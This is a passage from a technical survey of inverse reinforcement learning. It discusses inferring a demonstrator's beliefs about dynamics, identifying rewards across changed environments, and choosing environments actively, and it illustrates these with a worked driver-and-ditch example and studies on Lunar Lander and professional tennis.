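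A single task isn't enough to identify what a user believes about the dynamics. If he is known to want to reach a target, the learner can explain anything he does by supposing that he thinks every action leads there. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the user knows what the available actions can do but mixes up which is which. This helps when beliefs are close to reality, but it can't represent a driver who thinks a collapsed bridge is still standing, because no real action would take him across.

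In a simulated gridworld, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward of a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics when it assumed the real dynamics. It learned an accurate reward when it used the beliefs estimated by Reddy and colleagues' method. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which had to infer the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards too, but that in practice this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

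They also tested the algorithm on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of nine landing sites served as a task with a known reward. For each player, the algorithm found the physics settings, such as engine power and game speed, under which the player's actions would have made the most sense, and treated those settings as the player's beliefs about the game. With the inferred settings, the game ran more slowly than the real one.

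An assistant then used these beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go with each key press, and fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The improvement shows that the fitted beliefs were useful, but it is weaker evidence that players held them. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might help any player, whatever they believe about the dynamics. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead know the dynamics but be unable to plan with them fast enough. The study didn't infer any player's reward, and the fitted models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters.

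### What tennis players believe

Professional tennis should be a favourable case for rational expectations, because the players have hit thousands of serves and have a lot of money at stake. The reward is also unusually clear. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) give the server a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, then ask what he must believe about his chances.

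The server aims each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. The state is the score and the directions of the last two first serves, since repeating a serve may affect how well it works. If both players were in equilibrium, every direction would give the server the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise, he could gain by serving more often in the best direction. Anderson and colleagues reject this equality for most of the elite players they studied.

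They then used dynamic programming to find the best serves against each opponent's existing play. They estimated that these serves would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins 62 percent of games. The calculation assumes that the opponent doesn't adapt, and Anderson and colleagues advise against using the strategy because he eventually would.

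To explain the lost games, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which the server plans for the current serve, the current point or the whole service game. Planning for the current point usually fitted best. Players choose nearly as well as possible given the beliefs inferred with this model, so Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the loss to players' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

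The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Anderson and colleagues nearly always reject the model in which he plans furthest ahead, because it implies beliefs that are too pessimistic compared with the measured odds. The inferred beliefs also depend on the assumed reward. If a server enjoys long rallies, his serves will look like misjudgements under a model that counts only wins.

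Other evidence favours accurate beliefs. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to equilibrium and women's were somewhat less close. Anderson and colleagues argue that their test is more powerful because it includes body serves and covers the whole service game, while earlier studies treated each serve as a separate contest.

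### A prior that the demonstrator is well informed

Often no task has a known reward. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs together from logged data, with a prior that those beliefs are accurate. They maximise the average over the data of

log π(a|s) + λ log T̂(s'|s,a),

where T̂ is the believed transition model and the policy π is the soft solution for the current reward and T̂. A larger λ expresses more confidence that the demonstrator knows how the world works. With λ = 1 the formula matches Herman and colleagues' objective, although Wei and colleagues liken that method to λ = 0.001.

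Each step raises the value of the demonstrator's action relative to the average value of the policy's actions, as in Herman and colleagues' method. Updating the beliefs this way raises the probability they assign to good outcomes after the demonstrator's actions and to bad outcomes after other actions. To make the method work for robots, Wei and colleagues estimate the updates from simulated trajectories, some starting with the demonstrator's action and others with an action drawn from the policy.

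The shortcut example shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose a learner uses only the driver's choices and adjusts r and q together in small gradient steps. Starting from r = 0 and q = 50 percent, it lowers r, the value of the ditch, to −0.39 and raises q, the shortcut's failure probability, to 100 percent. Starting from r = −10 and q = 10 percent, it stops at r = −10.0 and q = 12.6 percent. Both answers fit the driver's choices perfectly, so the result depends on the starting values. In this example, any positive λ removes the problem by setting q to the recorded failure rate, which again amounts to assuming rational expectations.

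A large λ also changes what the model predicts where there are no data. T̂ can change there without contradicting any recorded transition, and training changes it to make the learner's own policy look worse. In the earlier example, where the world model lets cars drive through a wall to the goal, training would replace that prediction with a bad outcome. If the model came to predict that driving at the wall always ends in the ditch, matching the ditch visits would give r = −2.45, compared with the correct value of −1.77 and the −0.39 that resulted from the original error. The learner needs no separate uncertainty penalty, but its predictions about the wall are no longer evidence of what the driver believes.

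Wei and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with one rewarding corner. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the high rewards stayed near the corner. With λ at 0.001, or with a transition model fitted beforehand, they spread much further. The transition model learned with the weak prior (λ = 0.001) also included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal.

The experiments on simulated robots used ten expert trajectories and three sets of logged transitions for each of three robots. At least one of the two proposed algorithms beat the earlier methods in six of the nine settings and came close in two more. The scores for the earlier methods came from the earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues.

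These tests support the prior as a way to get good policies from limited data. They provide little evidence about beliefs, because the gridworld and robot experts had no mistaken beliefs to discover. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work. For an experienced demonstrator, the prior prevents the optimistic errors that joint fitting would produce. If the demonstrator's beliefs are wrong, the prior causes the method to attribute the resulting mistakes to the reward, and a more flexible reward will account for them without any loss of fit. Using tasks with known rewards avoids this problem, provided the demonstrator's beliefs stay the same across tasks.

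### Why a reward can fail on a repaired road

Suppose now that the driver knows the odds and the council repairs the road. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976, arguing that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. An inferred reward should still apply after such a change, but it can have the old dynamics built into it.

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics if the learner applies it to actual outcomes, because the bonuses and penalties cancel. But many methods infer a reward for each state and action, without the outcome. Suppose the shaping adds 10 when the driver reaches the ditch and subtracts 10 once he is in it. If the shortcut has a 50 percent chance of ending in the ditch, the inferred reward for taking it includes an average bonus of 5. After repairs cut that chance to 10 percent, the average bonus should be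 1, but the inferred reward still includes 5.

The table compares three rewards that fit the original behaviour exactly. The goal is worth 1 in each.

| Reward for taking the shortcut | Ditch reward | Shortcut trips before repairs | Predicted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1.77 | 20% | 43% |
| +5 | −11.77 | 20% | 98% |
| −5 | +8.23 | 20% | 1% |

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the starting distribution and transition model are fixed, the only ambiguity in the reward comes from this averaged kind of shaping and from changes to the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches. The result covers both finite and continuous states and actions.

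### Watching the demonstrator in two environments

The repairs can also help the learner if it observes the driver before and after them. Let D be the difference in reward between the goal and the ditch, and let c be how much he dislikes the shortcut itself, perhaps because of potholes. At a 50 percent chance of the ditch, his choices imply

0.5D + c = 1.39.

After the repairs he takes the shortcut on 43 percent of trips, which implies

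0.1D + c = 0.28.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D = 2.77, so c is zero. With both sets of choices, we can separate his dislike of the ditch from his dislike of the road.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Their formula gives a family of possible rewards for each environment, and the true reward belongs to both families. With 100 states and five actions, this gives 500 linear equations for the 200 unknown state values, 100 per environment. The reward is identified up to an added constant if the equation

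Φ(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) Φ(s') = Ψ(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) Ψ(s')

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions Φ and Ψ is constant. The subscripts refer to the two environments. Cao and colleagues call such environments value-distinguishing. Observing the demonstrator under two different discount factors can also be enough.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same altered reward, even unlimited observations of behaviour in both environments cannot distinguish the two rewards. The equations are linear, so a learner that knows both transition models can check for such potentials by computing the rank of the coefficient matrix. With 100 states, the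 reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 199.

Predicting behaviour in one known new environment can require less than predicting it in every environment, because the reward only has to be right about what affects choices there. Rawat and Rust report that Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified. By contrast, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a reward can generalise to new transition laws only if it is identified up to a constant.

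If the environments are too similar, small errors in the observed choices cause large errors in the estimated reward. When the chance of the ditch falls from 50 to 10 percent, an error of one percentage point in the driver's original 20 percent changes the estimate of D by about 0.16. When the chance falls only from 50 to 49 percent, the same error changes the estimate by about 6.

The driver must also know about the change. If nobody tells him about the repairs, he keeps taking the shortcut on 20 percent of trips. A learner that assumes he knows will solve the two equations and get D = 0 and c = 1.39, which would mean he doesn't mind the ditch and dislikes only the road. Observing someone in a second environment therefore doesn't correct for mistaken beliefs, and it can make the resulting error worse.

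### Choosing the environments

A laboratory can often change the dynamics easily, for example by altering the weight or friction of an object, while each new demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. In their setting, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the goal is to find a reward that works well under all the dynamics on the list.

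Their algorithm measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly. In the shortcut example, raising D by 2 and lowering c by 1 has no effect at a 50 percent chance of the ditch, so demonstrations under those odds provide no information about that combination. At a 10 percent chance, the same change makes the shortcut more attractive by 0.8, so demonstrations there are informative. For each option P, the learner computes

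gain(P) = the largest value over v of (vᵀ H(P) v) / (vᵀ H_total v),

where v is a direction in which the reward weights could change, H(P) is the matrix of second derivatives of the soft value with respect to those weights, and H_total adds up the same matrices for all demonstrations so far. The gain is large when P would reveal something the earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the algorithm starts by trying every option in turn until it has a reasonable estimate. It then repeatedly picks the option with the largest gain, collects demonstrations and updates the reward.

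After this warm-up, the loss in the worst listed environment shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments are listed. The theorem requires that the warm-up use at most half the demonstrations and that each batch not be too large. For environments not on the list, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

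Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available transition models. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new transition models. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the "uniform" lists, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two transition models, while in the "mixed" lists some pairs were much more alike than others.

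| Method | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward in one environment transferred worse than copying the behaviour seen there, even though transfer is the usual reason for inferring a reward. On the uniform lists, most of the improvement came from using several environments. Choosing them carefully added little on those lists but mattered more on the mixed lists.

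In a second test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing mazes without a warm-up worked as well after 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did after 100. The active method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The demonstrator wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that he had no preference among the ordinary cells.

The version without a warm-up did best in both tests, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The method also requires computing the best policy for every transition model on the list, so it helps when the reward is ambiguous but not when the dynamics are unknown. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had an accurate model of its new environment from the start.

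### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

Some counterfactuals (predictions about behaviour under changed conditions) are the same under every reward that fits the data. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) prove this for important classes of counterfactuals, while warning that others are sensitive to the analyst's assumptions.

The shortcut example includes both kinds. Suppose the council charges a toll on the shortcut that lowers the driver's reward by 1. The difference between the roads rises from 1.39 to 2.39, so he takes the shortcut on 8 percent of trips. The analyst can predict this without knowing the ditch reward or the driver's beliefs.

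If the council instead offers a free tow that makes the ditch less bad by 1, the difference falls by q, the probability he assigns to ending up in the ditch. The analyst then predicts that he will take the shortcut on 29 percent of trips if he thinks it fails half the time, and on 22 percent if he thinks it fails a tenth of the time. The analyst has to know q to make this prediction, but still doesn't need to know the ditch reward.

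We need both to predict how often he will take the shortcut after repairs cut the chance of the ditch to 10 percent. If he knew the old odds and hears about the repairs, he will take it on 43 percent of trips. If he believed all along that the chance was 10 percent, he will keep taking it on 20 percent of trips.
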